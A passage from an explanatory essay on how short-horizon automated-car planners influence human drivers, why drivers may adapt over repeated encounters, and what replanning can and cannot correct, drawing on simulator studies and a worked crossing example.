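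People could also adapt by planning across encounters, which does require a long horizon. On the first morning, the driver could hold speed to see what the car does. On average, this is 1 unit worse for the driver than easing off, but if the car always backs off, the driver does 1 unit better on every later morning. A planner with a 5-second window would never run this test, because all the benefit comes after the window ends. The experiments by Sagheb and colleagues don't show which kind of adaptation took place.

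### Drivers around real automated cars

All the driving experiments described here used simulators. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, say that research on how drivers respond to automated cars relies mostly on simulators, presumably because tests with real cars are risky and complex. They describe a study in which Brown and colleagues analyzed public videos of drivers around a real automated car. These videos capture natural reactions, but only in individual incidents, so they can't show how often people yield or whether the same person later stops yielding.

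Simulators allow more control, but most of the automated cars in them follow a preset program and can't react to the driver. Tests of interactive planners tend to be short. Scarì and colleagues count a study by Li and colleagues among the most comprehensive, yet each of its 24 participants met the car only three times. Three encounters are probably too few to detect the kind of change that Sagheb and colleagues found across 12.

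Scarì and colleagues tested Sadigh's planner in a simulated highway merge, with merges between human drivers as a baseline. They measured merging success, workload, how safe people felt and how they rated the other vehicle's driving, and they report critical differences in drivers' experience. The baseline matters because people who refuse to yield to an automated car might also refuse to yield to a person who merged the same way.

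Field data would also need careful comparisons, because average following distance can change even if drivers respond to each kind of vehicle as before. As automated trucks become more common, people may be behind a truck more often. They may also follow each kind of vehicle differently, which is a change in how they respond. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study of 63 drivers, separates these two effects.

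### What replanning can correct

Defenders of short-horizon planners can reply that a car doesn't need perfect predictions, because it replans several times a second. If a driver doesn't brake as predicted, the car can move back into its lane, as Sadigh's probing car did with distracted drivers. The simulated car that accelerated toward the crossing couldn't adjust, because it had to follow its plan to the end.

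Replanning works only if the car can see whether the other driver is yielding while it still has time to change course. In the crossing example, the car becomes due to arrive first after 0.75 seconds. A driver who takes half a second to react starts braking at 1.25 seconds. By then, the car is 5 meters from the crossing at 10 m/s and would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stop, which is about the limit for tires on a dry road. Even at 1 second it would have to brake at 6.7 m/s². So the car has to abandon its plan before it can see whether the driver is yielding, however often it replans. If both keep going, they reach the crossing about an eighth of a second apart. A slow nudge that the car can still undo for a second or two is much safer, because the driver has time to react and the car has time to respond.

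Replanning also can't correct an error that the car repeats in every cycle. The selfish car in Bansal and colleagues' study replanned every 0.2 seconds, but every plan relied on the same assumption that the person would work around it. A car can also get stuck by repeatedly predicting, wrongly, that drivers won't make room, as in Swamy and colleagues' simulations.

Over many encounters, replanning may even make a car lose its influence sooner. Each time the car backs off to avoid a collision, the driver learns that holding speed is safe, as happened on the three mornings in the example. Backing off less often would be dangerous, but the car might do better to nudge mainly when it is already ahead, since people in the merging experiment usually let the driver in front go first.
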